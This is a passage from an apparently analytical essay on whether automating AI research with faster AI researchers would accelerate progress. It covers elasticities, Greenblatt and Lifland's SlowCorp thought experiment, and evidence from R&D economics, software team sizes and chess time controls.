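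But he also pointed out that the conclusion depends on how experiments are measured. Researchers may need experiments large enough to be relevant to the biggest models, say a hundredth the size of the largest training run. Those runs have grown so much that a company may be able to afford no more such experiments than it could ten years ago. By this measure, the ratio of the two inputs has changed little, and the history is compatible with a much tighter bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the matter by studying how companies responded as computing power became cheaper relative to labour, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the pair's findings as inconclusive.

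### What speed does to r

The uncertainty about speed also makes it harder to tell whether AI progress would accelerate by itself. The usual test is whether r is above 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, derives this test by assuming that research input grows in proportion to the level of the software, A, without distinguishing between more AI researchers and faster ones.

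As an illustration, let λ be 0.5 and β be 0.4, so that r is 1.25. Suppose total thinking still grows in proportion to A, but half of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, comes from speed. When A quadruples, the company then has twice as many AI researchers, each thinking twice as fast. If k is the share of growth that comes from speed, and the outside pace stays the same, the corrected value is

r = ((1 − k) × λ + k × σ) / β

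With k at 0.5 and σ at 1, r rises to about 1.9, and each doubling of the software takes 78 percent as long as the one before. With σ at 0.2, r falls to about 0.9, and each doubling takes 4 percent longer than the last. A forecaster using headcount alone would have expected each doubling to take 93 percent as long as the one before. Even if the historical estimate of r were accurate, that forecast would be wrong in the second case about whether progress speeds up or slows down.

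In general, speed raises r if σ is greater than λ and lowers it if σ is smaller. But σ changes as researchers get faster. In the project that is 60 percent thinking, r would start at about 1.4. By the time the researchers thought 3.5 times as fast as humans, σ would have fallen to 0.3 and r to 1. The software would then be about 12 times as efficient, and any further growth split in the same way would slow down.

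However, the outside pace may increase. Forethought notes that experiments and training runs have become more efficient, and that AI researchers could continue to speed them up. In the example with σ at 0.2, the outside pace has an elasticity of 0.8, so even small gains there have a large effect. If every 1 percent improvement in software made everything outside thought 0.07 percent faster, r would be back above 1.

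### Is the headcount forecast a floor?

If σ were 0.2 and λ were 0.5, a company would have no reason to spend half its software gains on speed. It could run more copies at the old speed and keep an r of 1.25. If σ were 0.8, it could do better by choosing speed. Forecasts based on headcount would then be a lower bound, because the company can always run more copies instead.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar argument, estimating that on current trends, AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year if companies used every gain to run more AI researchers. It treats this as a likely underestimate because companies could also double each AI researcher's serial reasoning time or run smarter models, and would presumably do whatever worked best. The clock argument gives an upper limit. Since σ can't exceed 1, r can't exceed 1/β if the outside pace stays fixed and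 λ is no more than 1. In the example, r would lie between 1.25 and 2.5, and progress would accelerate at any value in that range.

That would be a strong conclusion from headcount data, but it holds only if λ remains valid at headcounts no field has had. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Even in the paper's conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

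A footnote in the paper shows how much depends on whether λ stays constant. With a constant λ of 0.75, ten million times the research effort would make progress about 180,000 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The footnote then lets λ fall as the easily shared tasks run out, by replacing the power law with a logarithm that has the same elasticity today. The same increase in effort now raises productivity growth from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent, only 13 times as fast, and the elasticity falls to about 0.06. The paper concedes that its case for a century of progress in a decade would then no longer be clear, especially once ideas also get harder to find.

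The logarithm can't describe the past, because it implies no progress with about a quarter of today's research effort. But every existing record would fit if progress followed the standard equation up to today's headcount and the logarithm beyond it. The identification problem therefore applies to very large headcounts as well as to speed. A hard ceiling on useful headcount, such as Trammell's, would weaken the floor even more.

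Davidson objects to formulas that flatten out in this way. He argues that if they applied to other sciences, there would have been no point in expanding research beyond a certain size, and that no science has ever reached such a limit. This is some evidence against a ceiling close to today's headcount. But other sciences grew over decades, with time to develop new tools and questions for the extra people, and none had to absorb a ten-million-fold increase in ten years.

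λ could also be higher for AI researchers than for people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that about half of the apparent waste in larger research workforces comes from hiring less able people as a field expands. The thousandth copy of an AI model is as able as the first. On that account λ would be closer to 1 for AI, and the floor would be higher than human data suggest.

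A more serious problem is that equipment usually increased along with the number of human researchers. According to Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, while its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year. A λ estimated from headcount in such a period includes some of the benefit of the extra chips, but a company that uses software gains to run more AI researchers gets no new chips with them.

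This matters most when σ is low. If faster researchers would mostly wait for experiments, extra copies would wait for the same ones. With the equipment fixed, doubling speed should help at least as much as doubling the number of copies, apart from any loss in the variety of ideas. A σ of 0.2 would therefore suggest that the λ for copies alone is not much above 0.2. With β still at 0.4, the floor would be close to 0.5 instead of 1.25.

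## Whether imagining slower researchers can replace the missing data

No laboratory has employed people who think 50 times as fast as everyone else, and it is hard to picture what such a laboratory would achieve. A laboratory whose researchers think 50 times more slowly may be easier to picture. Greenblatt, whose method for converting workers into speed came up earlier, worked with Lifland to estimate what the fast laboratory could do by imagining the slow one, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025). An intuition pump is an example meant to bring out what people already believe. In this one, readers compare three imaginary companies.

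### Three companies

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work on AI research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at the median of a leading AI company | A mix, as at a leading company that has hired quickly | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
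| Total computing | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

An H100-year is the computing that one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, does in a year. NormalCorp represents a leading AI company a few years from now. It has about 300 experienced researchers and engineers and perhaps a fifth of the best thousand in the world, but most of its staff are ordinary technology workers.

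The table represents differences in thinking speed as differences in time, so everyone in it thinks at normal human speed. SlowCorp represents a company whose staff think 50 times more slowly than people do, so they do about a week of thinking in a calendar year. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose 200,000 AI researchers each do 50 years of thinking in a calendar year. All three companies can do the same total amount of computing, so they differ only in their researchers.

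Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year to match everything SlowCorp discovers about algorithms in its week, which would make SlowCorp at least ten times slower. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar to the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, because each gives the company 50 times as much thinking time and more and better staff. AutomatedCorp should therefore make progress at least about ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times as fast.

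By the same reasoning, someone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect little speedup from automation. Greenblatt asks for an explanation from people who believe that SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp but that AutomatedCorp would be only modestly faster.

He considers the size of this speed-up the biggest point of disagreement about whether automating AI research would make AI progress much faster. If it were more than 20-fold, he would find it hard to see how a company could make less than three years' worth of AI progress in the first year, counting gains from both more computing and better algorithms. In an August interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), he argued that full automation could compress four or five years of progress into one.

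### How much of the result comes from speed

This comparison changes the speed, number and quality of researchers all at once, and Greenblatt guesses only the combined effect. Comparing NormalCorp with a company that had the same 4,000 staff but only one week to work would have isolated the effect of speed.

His formula for effective labour, in which speed counts in full and headcount is raised to the power λ, gives a rough way to separate them. At the λ of 0.7 that he uses here, cutting the staff to a fifth reduces effective labour by a factor of 3.1, while slower thinking reduces it by a factor of 50. Suppose progress depends on effective labour raised to some fixed power. The power that makes all the changes together worth a factor of 10 or 20 then shows how much speed would be worth by itself:

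| Effect of all three changes | Speed alone, if quality makes no difference | Speed alone, if the change in quality is worth a fourfold change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | 10 | 6 |

The fourfold figure for quality is only an illustration. The speed elasticity σ in the table ranges from about 0.36 to 0.59, close to the 0.5 that Davidson and Houlden assumed. So Greenblatt's guess of 20 is less extreme than it looks, though neither his guess nor their assumption comes from a measurement.

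Speed in the table also includes some things that the definition used so far leaves out. Greenblatt's factor of 50 includes a factor of three because AI researchers work around the clock. It also includes gains from better coordination between copies and from handing easy tasks to weaker, faster models. An AI researcher would then get through a given chain of thought at most about 17 times as fast as a human. This doesn't affect the comparison with SlowCorp, but it matters when applying the result to a model that writes 50 times as fast as a person thinks.

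Speed matters even more when the alternative is a larger workforce. AutomatedCorp's 200,000 fast researchers do as much thinking in a year as ten million at human speed, and Greenblatt assumes that either workforce would need about a fifth of the company's chips. He uses a λ of 0.3 for growth beyond 4,000 staff. If that value held up to ten million, the larger workforce would provide about 10 times NormalCorp's effective labour, compared with 160 times for the faster one. By the same calculation as in the table, leaving out quality, progress would be 4 times as fast as NormalCorp's with the larger workforce and 20 times as fast with the faster one.

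### Why SlowCorp has 800 staff

Since AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many researchers as NormalCorp, a symmetrical SlowCorp would have 80. Greenblatt gives it 800 because he expects each additional researcher to matter less in a large company than in a small one. Greenblatt and Lifland express this as

(4,000 / 800)^0.7 ≈ (200,000 / 4,000)^0.3

λ is 0.7 below 4,000 researchers and 0.3 above. The left side then comes to 3.1 and the right side to 3.2, so losing four-fifths of the staff hurts about as much as growing to 50 times its size helps. A λ that falls as staff grows fits Greenblatt's earlier reactions to a λ of 0.4.

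Nobody has measured λ for an AI company with 200,000 researchers, and the estimated speed-up depends heavily on it. With the other assumptions unchanged, the estimate of 20 would fall to 10 if the additional researchers contributed nothing, and rise to about 50 if λ stayed at 0.7.

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* thought 10 more likely than 20 because research is so hard to divide. The commenter suggested that a thousand AI research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt answered that even with a λ of 0.4, having 50 times the staff would be equivalent to a fivefold increase in speed, which is small beside the 50-fold increase that AutomatedCorp also gets. He had already assumed that identical copies would not tend to have identical ideas, which would otherwise be the most obvious source of duplication.

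### The aliens' version of the question

The inference needs a reason to think speeding researchers up would help about as much as slowing them down would hurt. Greenblatt offers one by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans. Their best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones, but the aliens have about as much computing power as we do.

The aliens could imagine the same three companies, with their own as NormalCorp. For them, the step to AutomatedCorp would be much like our step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, which Greenblatt thinks is worth at least a factor of ten. An alien would be badly wrong to argue that computing power was the real limit and that faster thinkers would hardly help. Unless we have reason to think our position differs from theirs, we should expect a similar gain from our own next step.

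He accepts two kinds of reason. One is a detailed account of how AI research works that shows the benefits running out near human speed, though he doubts anyone could be confident in such an account without experiments. The other is an experiment that varies the researchers and measures the result. General patterns from other sciences or economic history don't qualify, because the aliens could cite them just as easily.

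Imagining slower researchers provides a good argument against treating human speed as a natural limit. The speed of human thought didn't evolve to suit AI research, so it would be a coincidence if the benefits of faster thinking stopped at exactly that speed. But they could stop at a speed close to it, and observations of human laboratories are relevant to whether they do.

Under Amdahl's law, if human research is half thinking and half waiting, aliens who think 2,500 times more slowly than we do would make progress 49 times as fast if their thinking sped up 50-fold. The same speedup would make progress 26 times as fast for aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do and twice as fast for humans, but it would barely help minds already 50 times as fast as ours. Most of these species would be right to expect the next 50-fold speedup to have an effect similar to the last one. Humans would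 be wrong to expect this, but they could discover their mistake by noticing that they spent half their research time waiting.

Davidson made a similar point when Greenblatt presented an earlier version of the argument to him, which imagined aliens who think ten times more slowly. He said those aliens would have more chips than they could write experiments for, and would not ask for more. Human researchers do ask for more, and companies pay high salaries for talent, so both chips and labour seem to be limiting progress. He conceded that even slow aliens could probably use extra chips, for instance to search automatically through many possible model designs. He said the aliens were probably the strongest argument against his own version of the bottleneck, though not a devastating one.

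Researchers' requests are weak evidence, since few would turn down more chips at someone else's expense. Still, these requests distinguish us from the aliens, as does the testimony of the five researchers Forethought interviewed, most of whom named the running time of experiments as the main limit. Greenblatt's symmetry is the right starting point for someone who knows nothing about how AI laboratories spend their time, but a little knowledge is reason to move away from it.

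### What can anyone do in a week?

Much of SlowCorp's disadvantage may arise because the example represents slower thinking as less time to work. People need time to start a project and to switch between tasks, so a year of work may produce far more than 50 times as much as a week. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks to make up for this. They add that 50 continuous years may be worth more than 50 separate years for the same reasons, but they still expect cutting a year to a week to have a larger effect than extending a year to 50.

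Another reason to discount start-up time is that researchers who had always thought slowly would already be in the middle of their projects when any given year began. They would have finished getting started long before, even if it had taken them decades, whereas a company that opens on Monday and closes on Sunday has to fit all its start-up work into that week.

Chips cause a similar difficulty. SlowCorp has 500 million of them so that it can do a year's computing in a week, but the updates in a training run happen in sequence, and adding chips doesn't make that sequence 50 times shorter. One commenter couldn't ignore this and proposed another version, in which every company has 50 years and 200,000 chips. SlowCorp's staff work one four-hour session a year, and the chips keep running while they are away. The commenter expected this SlowCorp to achieve much more than the original, but still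 far less than AutomatedCorp.

Greenblatt answered that readers should ignore any advantage or disadvantage in how quickly a single computation can finish. They could imagine SlowCorp with ten million chips that each run 50 times as fast as an H100, and AutomatedCorp with ten million that each run 50 times slower than one. That is the right comparison, because experiments would seem to finish 50 times sooner to people who thought 50 times more slowly. The commenter pointed out that SlowCorp would also need networks, website access and parts deliveries to be 50 times faster. Greenblatt thought these made little difference to AI progress over a year. The commenter agreed that readers should set all this aside, but reported being unable to.

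The version with one session a year is easier to imagine correctly. A researcher spends one morning reading the results of last year's experiments and choosing new ones. Whether that company would be ten times slower than NormalCorp depends on how much progress it loses because nobody has time to think carefully about the next experiment. Another commenter similarly described AI researchers as more people with more time to think between experiments, and tentatively expected the returns to additional thinking to diminish quickly.

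### A company that had always been slow

NormalCorp has 2,500 chips per researcher, and SlowCorp has 625,000. A commenter asked what anyone would do with that many, and argued that SlowCorp fails mainly because AI companies have fitted their methods to the researchers and chips they actually have. The enormous growth in computing power took many years, which gave the field time to adapt.

The commenter expected that companies that had always worked under SlowCorp's limits would have developed training methods that spread a run over many more chips and finished it in a day. They would also have automated the work of trying out different settings, instead of leaving it to people. They might have learned a year or two earlier to improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer. Such a company would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the gap would be smaller than for a company suddenly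 placed under the same limits in today's industry.

Only part of SlowCorp's handicap implies an advantage for AutomatedCorp. SlowCorp's lack of labour slows it, so AutomatedCorp's extra labour should make it faster. But unsuitable methods also slow SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp's methods would be unsuitable too, at least at first. It has one chip per researcher for each year of thought, which is even further from NormalCorp's ratio than SlowCorp's is. The commenter thought AutomatedCorp would have enough labour to fix this, so the mismatch might not slow it much, but it wouldn't speed it up.

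If half of a tenfold slowdown came from unsuitable methods, for example, the labour itself would account for a factor of five, and AutomatedCorp should expect a gain of about five instead of ten. Nobody knows the right correction. The commenter tried to imagine a SlowCorp that had developed under its own limits and gave up, writing "who even knows what that world looks like". This is the most serious objection to the exercise, because the slow company that would make the comparison fair is about as unfamiliar as AutomatedCorp, and the exercise relies on slow researchers being easier to imagine than fast ones.

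### Too little water and too much

Greenblatt and Lifland raise an objection to their own argument. A company balances its spending on researchers and chips, so SlowCorp may lose much more from having slower researchers than AutomatedCorp gains from having faster ones. Similarly, a wheat field would produce very little with a hundredth of its usual water, but a hundred times the usual water would hardly help.

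They doubt that this makes much difference, for two reasons. First, computing power has grown enormously since 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet set off the deep-learning boom, yet neither input has become useless. Second, companies can't simply hire faster people, or much better ones, so no company chose human speed because it suited its stock of chips.

The second reason is right about speed, but companies choose how many people to hire and how many chips to buy. A company of slow aliens would adjust too, perhaps by hiring more aliens, until another dollar did as much good spent on staff as on chips. Rough balance at such a company is therefore no coincidence, whatever the speed of its staff. If its researchers suddenly became 50 times as fast, the company would have to buy more chips to restore the balance. AutomatedCorp can't do that, because its total computing is fixed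 at the same amount as NormalCorp's.

Davidson replied that the scarce input might be experiments close in size to the biggest training runs, as in his own discussion of bottlenecks. He thought that if computing power had grown but nobody had been allowed to run anything larger than AlexNet, the extra chips would probably have stopped helping, because there would have been too few people to plan so many small experiments.

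Greenblatt replied that a handful of people could still have used the chips by having programs search through huge numbers of designs. Davidson agreed, but couldn't see an equivalent for a company with abundant thinking and few chips. Automated search would make SlowCorp less slow than it first appears, because a few researchers could use many chips, but there is no obvious way for many fast researchers to do without experiments.

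Greenblatt also suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models. It might optimise its methods for training runs of about 10^25 operations, a thousandth of the size it could otherwise manage, and run many experiments close to that size. He estimated that this would set AutomatedCorp back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which it could make up in about eleven weeks at 20 times the normal pace. Davidson called the strategy plausible but, like one of Forethought's interviewees, doubted that very small models could reveal every useful method.

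Another commenter had the same doubt, and guessed that companies test new methods on models at least a hundredth of the final size. Greenblatt replied that a strong version of this view would make all past progress irrelevant to larger future models, yet researchers still use transformers and other designs first tested at much smaller sizes. The commenter agreed that gains accumulate and claimed only that each new one takes more resources. Some discoveries clearly do carry over to larger models, but AutomatedCorp's speed-up depends on how many do, and imagining SlowCorp doesn't help us estimate that.

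### Which guesses are consistent with each other

According to the clock argument, researchers who think 50 times more slowly make exactly a fiftieth of the progress that ordinary researchers would make if everything else in the laboratory ran 50 times as fast. So if slower thinking alone made SlowCorp ten times slower, ordinary researchers with equipment 50 times as fast would make progress at five times their usual rate. A guess about SlowCorp is therefore a guess about the value of faster equipment, and turning it into a guess about faster thinking requires a further assumption.

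Under each assumption in the next table, researchers who thought 50 times more slowly would make progress ten times more slowly. The number and quality of researchers stay the same throughout.

| Assumption | Pace if thinking is 2 times as fast | Pace if thinking is 50 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| σ is 0.59 at every speed | 1.5 | 10 |
| Thinking and equipment matter equally at human speed, with ρ at −0.2 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
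| Amdahl's law, with research 18 percent thinking | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Only the first row has the symmetry that Greenblatt argues for. As the third row shows, a sceptic can consistently expect SlowCorp to be crippled and AutomatedCorp to be barely faster. But the sceptic must then accept that people at today's AI companies spend less than a fifth of each project thinking, and that doubling their speed would add only 10 percent to progress. Among the five researchers Forethought interviewed, the smallest gain implied by any answer was about a third.

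The exercise is useful as a test because it can make people with strong views about AutomatedCorp say what they believe about ordinary laboratories, where others can check. It can't measure the value of speed, because every number in it comes from a guess. A trial with researchers only twice as fast as usual could probably rule out the third row. Distinguishing between the first two rows would be much harder, although their estimates for AutomatedCorp differ by a factor of two.

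## What human work under varied deadlines and team sizes shows

Managers can't make their staff think faster, but they do change how many people work on a project and how long those people have. Records of real projects give a rough idea of how many extra people it takes to make up for having less time. These changes are usually only a few-fold, far smaller than the 50-fold differences between Greenblatt's imagined companies.

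### Trying approaches together or in turn

In the 1950s the economist Richard Nelson studied the choice between parallel and serial research for the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he argued that competing projects make most sense when the Air Force wants a large advance, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

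In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), a revision of a 2007 paper, Scherer returns to Nelson's example of a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 percent chance of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months.

| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
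| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Five at once | $104 million | 42.3 months |
| Up to three in turn, stopping at a good one | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Nelson compared only the parallel plans. Scherer added serial plans, such as the one in the last row, which is the cheapest and slowest in the table.

Adding prototypes can't bring the expected time below 40 months, because even a good design needs two 20-month stages. A contractor that did everything twice as fast could complete the serial plan in about 33 months. But much of the work on a fighter is building and flying it, and we can't tell from the example how much of each stage is spent thinking.

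An earlier paper, *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966), can be used to calculate how much adding researchers speeds up a project. Suppose a laboratory has 60 ideas to try, each with a 5 percent chance of success, and each trial takes one researcher a month. Sixty researchers can try everything in one month, with a 95 percent chance that something works. One researcher who tries the ideas in turn and stops at the first success needs about 19 months on average. Sixty times as many researchers are therefore only about 19 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 0.72.

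The loss arises because most of the sixty researchers in this laboratory try ideas that a single researcher would never have reached, not because they get in each other's way. One researcher working 60 times as fast, with trials that also ran 60 times as fast, would finish in about a third of a month, so for this problem a 60-fold increase in speed is worth three times as much as a 60-fold increase in headcount.

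Most of that advantage comes with very little serial work. Splitting the trials into two rounds cuts the expected number from 60 to 36. Four rounds cut it to 27, and even trying ideas one by one cuts it only to 19. Scherer found a similar pattern in profits, which rose substantially when a company moved from one round to two but hardly changed with a third or fourth.

However, these calculations assume that researchers learn nothing from failures. Scherer points out that learning from each trial strengthens the case for working in series, though sharing ideas between simultaneous trials has the opposite effect. Thomas Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp. If each failure helped him choose the next material, a much faster Edison could have beaten a crowd of Edisons working at normal speed by far more than three to one. Yudkowsky's argument about serial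 depth depends on how much researchers learn from each step, which we can't determine from the model.

Large groups of researchers also duplicate work. Scherer simulated research as throwing darts at a board with 100 possible payoffs, where repeat hits on the same payoff counted for nothing. Of 100 random throws, about 36 were repeats. A single fast researcher could at least remember which projects were finished.

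### The price of finishing sooner

In a 1962 book, Peck and Scherer listed several ways to shorten a development project, including assigning more people, starting a step before the previous one has yielded all its information, and pursuing several approaches at once. All three raise the project's cost. Economists measure the increase by the elasticity of cost with respect to time, written here as ε (epsilon). If ε is 2, finishing 1 percent sooner costs about 2 percent more.

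This can be converted into λ if all the money goes on wages. Cost is then headcount multiplied by time. Write T for the time a project takes. If cost is proportional to T^(−ε), headcount must be proportional to T^(−1−ε), and so

λ = 1 / (1 + ε)

An ε of 1 means that finishing in half the time costs twice as much. The company needs four times the staff for half as long, so λ is 0.5.

Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) studied this trade-off, and what determines ε, in 29 product innovations. David Teece's *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* did the same for 20 projects that set up factories abroad using American technology. Finishing sooner cost more, and ε was higher for large projects and for technology that nobody had yet sold commercially. A higher ε means a lower λ. If the pattern extends to research, adding people should help least on the newest work, which is where AI companies would most like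 to use their AI researchers.

But ε reflects the benefits of waiting as well as the difficulty of dividing work. A company that takes an extra year over a project can use what other companies discover in that year, and may be able to buy better equipment. Researchers who thought twice as fast would have more time to think but would get no extra discoveries from outside, so a λ derived from ε probably overstates how many ordinary researchers they could replace.

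The trade-off between speed and cost can also disappear. Scherer recalls that General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Offices and managers cost money for as long as a project runs, so up to a point finishing sooner saves money.

### Adding programmers

Software provides far more data, and writing it involves much less waiting for physical equipment. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The reasoning, according to the *Brooks's Law* entry in a programmers' dictionary, is that the benefit of dividing the work grows in proportion to the number of programmers, while the effort of communicating and merging their work grows with the square of that number. The number of possible pairs, for example,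 rises from 10 with five programmers to 1,225 with fifty.

Larry Putnam tried to measure the effect using projects from the US Army. He gives the result in QSM's *Familiar Metric Management*, published by his software-estimation company:

size = productivity × effort^(1/3) × time^(4/3)

For a program of a given size, effort (total person-months) is proportional to 1/time^4, so ε is 4 and λ is 0.2. Finishing in half the time would take 16 times the effort and 32 times the staff.

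If the deadline stays fixed instead, the equation implies that doubling the staff yields 26 percent more software, whereas giving the same staff twice as much time yields 3.2 times as much. A team that did everything twice as fast would achieve that 3.2-fold increase by the original deadline. Putnam quotes a newspaper article about film studios, according to which hiring 20 people for 100 days differs from hiring 100 people for 20 days because "you need time to reflect". Twenty people who thought five times as fast could do 100 days of reflection in 20 days.

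The evidence for the fourth power is poor. In 1984 Putnam's company looked for groups of projects with similar size and productivity and found an ε of about 4.2, but from only 23 projects. A larger comparison gave 3.6. Several years later, software researchers pointed out that the company had used the fourth-power law itself to calculate the productivity figures in that larger comparison, and Putnam concedes that this made the reasoning circular.

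His company then compared projects by team size, a comparison that doesn't depend on the equation. For programs of 100,000 lines, teams of at least 20 people took 8.9 months and 178 person-months. Teams of five or fewer took 9.1 months and 24.5 person-months. On average, the large teams had more than seven times the staff and finished 2 percent sooner, which implies a λ of about 0.01.

Few managers would hire seven times the staff to gain six days, so something else probably explains the larger teams. Trammell warns that experiments on parallel research must separate the penalty for adding people from the growing difficulty of the problems. Comparing programs of the same length partly separates the two, but two programs of 100,000 lines can differ greatly in difficulty. If companies gave the harder programs to larger teams, the comparison would make extra people look useless even if they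 helped a great deal.

In a 2019 column in Communications of the ACM, the software engineer Bertrand Meyer rejects Brooks's law as merely a description of bad management. He prefers a result from a survey by Steve McConnell. The studies and cost models in that survey give different costs for shortening a schedule, but in all of them, extra staff can't shorten a well-planned schedule by more than 25 percent.

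This would make a project at most a third faster, which resembles Trammell's ceiling on useful headcount more than a constant λ. With a constant λ of 0.2, a company would reach that limit with about four times the staff, and 50 times the staff would make progress 2.2 times as fast, well above the survey's limit. But the limit applies to one project, and a field can put extra people on other projects. It also wouldn't apply to speeding up the programmers, since a team in which everything ran twice as fast would finish in half the time.

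### Counting changes to shared code

GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together, records who changed what and when. Two research teams at ETH Zurich used these records to study how output changes with team size, and reached opposite conclusions. Didier Sornette's team found that output rose more than proportionally in 104 of 164 projects, which would put λ above 1. Ingo Scholtes's team found that output rose less than proportionally in all 58 of its projects.

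Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, applied Scholtes's method to the projects Sornette's team had studied, and the Sornette team's method to Scholtes's projects. Scholtes had chosen only projects with more than 50 contributors. Gut and Goldman found that the disagreement came more from the methods than from the choice of projects, which both sides had blamed. Sornette's team had averaged only the statistically significant results, which excluded estimates close to zero. In Scholtes's method, the first few days of a project strongly influenced the result.

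The researchers also defined team size differently. Sornette's team counted the people active in each five-day window and the files they changed in that window, so a busy week would raise both counts even if neither caused the other. Scholtes's team counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days, including people who had made one small change and left. If large projects attract more such people, output per person falls even though the regular programmers are no less productive.

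Maillart and Sornette's *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) quotes the size of the effect in Scholtes's 58 projects. Output per person fell as teams grew, in proportion to team size raised to the power −0.24 or −0.36, depending on the measure of output. Total output is output per person multiplied by team size, so these exponents correspond to a λ of 0.76 or 0.64.

The most careful of these studies is *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022). They took 201 active projects, spread roughly evenly across team sizes from 2 to 1,711, removed duplicates and automated changes, and merged accounts belonging to the same person. When a team doubled, output per person fell by 22 to 30 percent, depending on the measure, so total output rose by 40 to 56 percent. This puts λ between 0.49 and 0.64.

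That estimate compares teams in which each programmer edits the code of the same number of colleagues. In practice, programmers in larger teams edit the code of more colleagues, and those who do so tend to produce more. Enlarging a real team might therefore reduce output per person by less than the estimate suggests.

More fundamentally, these studies measure the amount of code changed. If two programmers solve the same problem separately, both solutions count, but two researchers who have the same idea have produced only one idea. So λ could well be lower for research than for code, even if both estimates were perfect.

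### Where the 0.4 comes from

The value of 0.4 for λ appears repeatedly in the debate about AI research. Greenblatt once told a commenter that it was about the harshest penalty he had heard of, and that he believed it came from studies of software engineering, without naming any. *GATE* took its 0.4 from the chess program Stockfish, which is also a software project, so the two may share an origin. The studies of human work give these values:

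| Evidence | Implied λ |
|---|---|
| Sixty independent trials, from the assumptions in Scherer | 0.72 |
| Putnam's equation, same program finished sooner | 0.2 |
| Putnam's equation, more software by the same deadline | 0.33 |
| Large and small teams, QSM | 0.01 |
| 58 GitHub projects, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* | 0.64 to 0.76 |
| 201 GitHub projects, Gote and colleagues | 0.49 to 0.64 |

None of the estimates in the table gives 0.4, though it is well within their range, and an ε of 1.5 would produce it exactly. Comstock, Jiang and Davies write in *Economies and Diseconomies of Scale in Software Development* that there is no consensus on how project size, team size and productivity are related, and the spread of estimates in the table is consistent with that.

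The better GitHub evidence favours a λ of roughly 0.5 to 0.75 for ordinary programming, which implies that large teams lose less output per person than they would at 0.4. In Greenblatt's formula for effective labour, one researcher at ten times the speed matches 100 ordinary ones if λ is 0.5 and about 22 if it is 0.75. Better software studies could narrow this range but not test the formula itself.

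### Thinking time in chess

Chess players don't wait for experiments or learn of other people's discoveries during a game. Giving them less time therefore resembles slowing their thinking much more closely than giving engineers an earlier deadline does. A player with 25 minutes can do as much thinking as one who has 150 minutes but thinks six times more slowly.

Chess players' strength is measured in Elo points. A good club player is rated about 1600, a master 2200 and a world championship contender 2800. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025) estimates how well people play by comparing their moves with a chess program's evaluations. In standard tournament games, players have 150 minutes for their first 60 moves. Regan found that they play 240 points worse with 25 minutes and 575 points worse with 5 minutes, each with a margin of about 25 points.

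Going from 5 minutes to 25 therefore adds about 144 points per doubling of time, and going from 25 to 150 adds about 93. Extra thinking time keeps helping across this 30-fold range, but each doubling helps less than the one before. If the gains kept shrinking, making players 50 times as fast at the standard time limit would add at most about 525 points. A master would then play nearly as well as a championship contender, and a good club player would come close to master level.

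The researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about whether more time to think would help AI researchers choose better experiments. In chess, more time does produce better choices, with diminishing returns, but there is no known way to convert Elo points into a rate of discovery. A chess player chooses among a few dozen legal moves, while a researcher with more time can also look for options nobody has thought of and build on the results for years.

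Regan's measurements also cover only games played at the normal pace or faster. Like SlowCorp, they show how much worse people do with less time to think than usual, so the gain from more time has to be extrapolated.

Chess also shows how badly ordinary records can mislead. Regan looked at players rated between 2000 and 2200 in a single event and sorted their moves by how long each had taken. Moves made within ten seconds were of superhuman quality, rated about 3235, while moves that took over 15 minutes rated about 1410, worse than a good club player's. This wasn't because thinking made the players worse, but because they moved quickly when the best move was obvious and thought for a long time when they were in difficulty. Only a change in the time limit, which affects easy and hard positions alike, reveals that thinking helps. Similarly, if companies put more people on their hardest projects,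 large teams would look less productive than they are, and Putnam's comparison of large and small teams doesn't correct for this.

Contests between one player and many are less informative. Kasparov's game against the Internet can't separate the effect of numbers from the effect of skill. A fairer test would compare six equally strong players, who have 25 minutes to choose their moves together, with one such player who has 150 minutes alone, so that both sides have the same total thinking time. By Regan's figures, the six would have to play 240 rating points better than any of them could alone in 25 minutes to match the single player.

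## What AI systems run faster, longer or in larger numbers show

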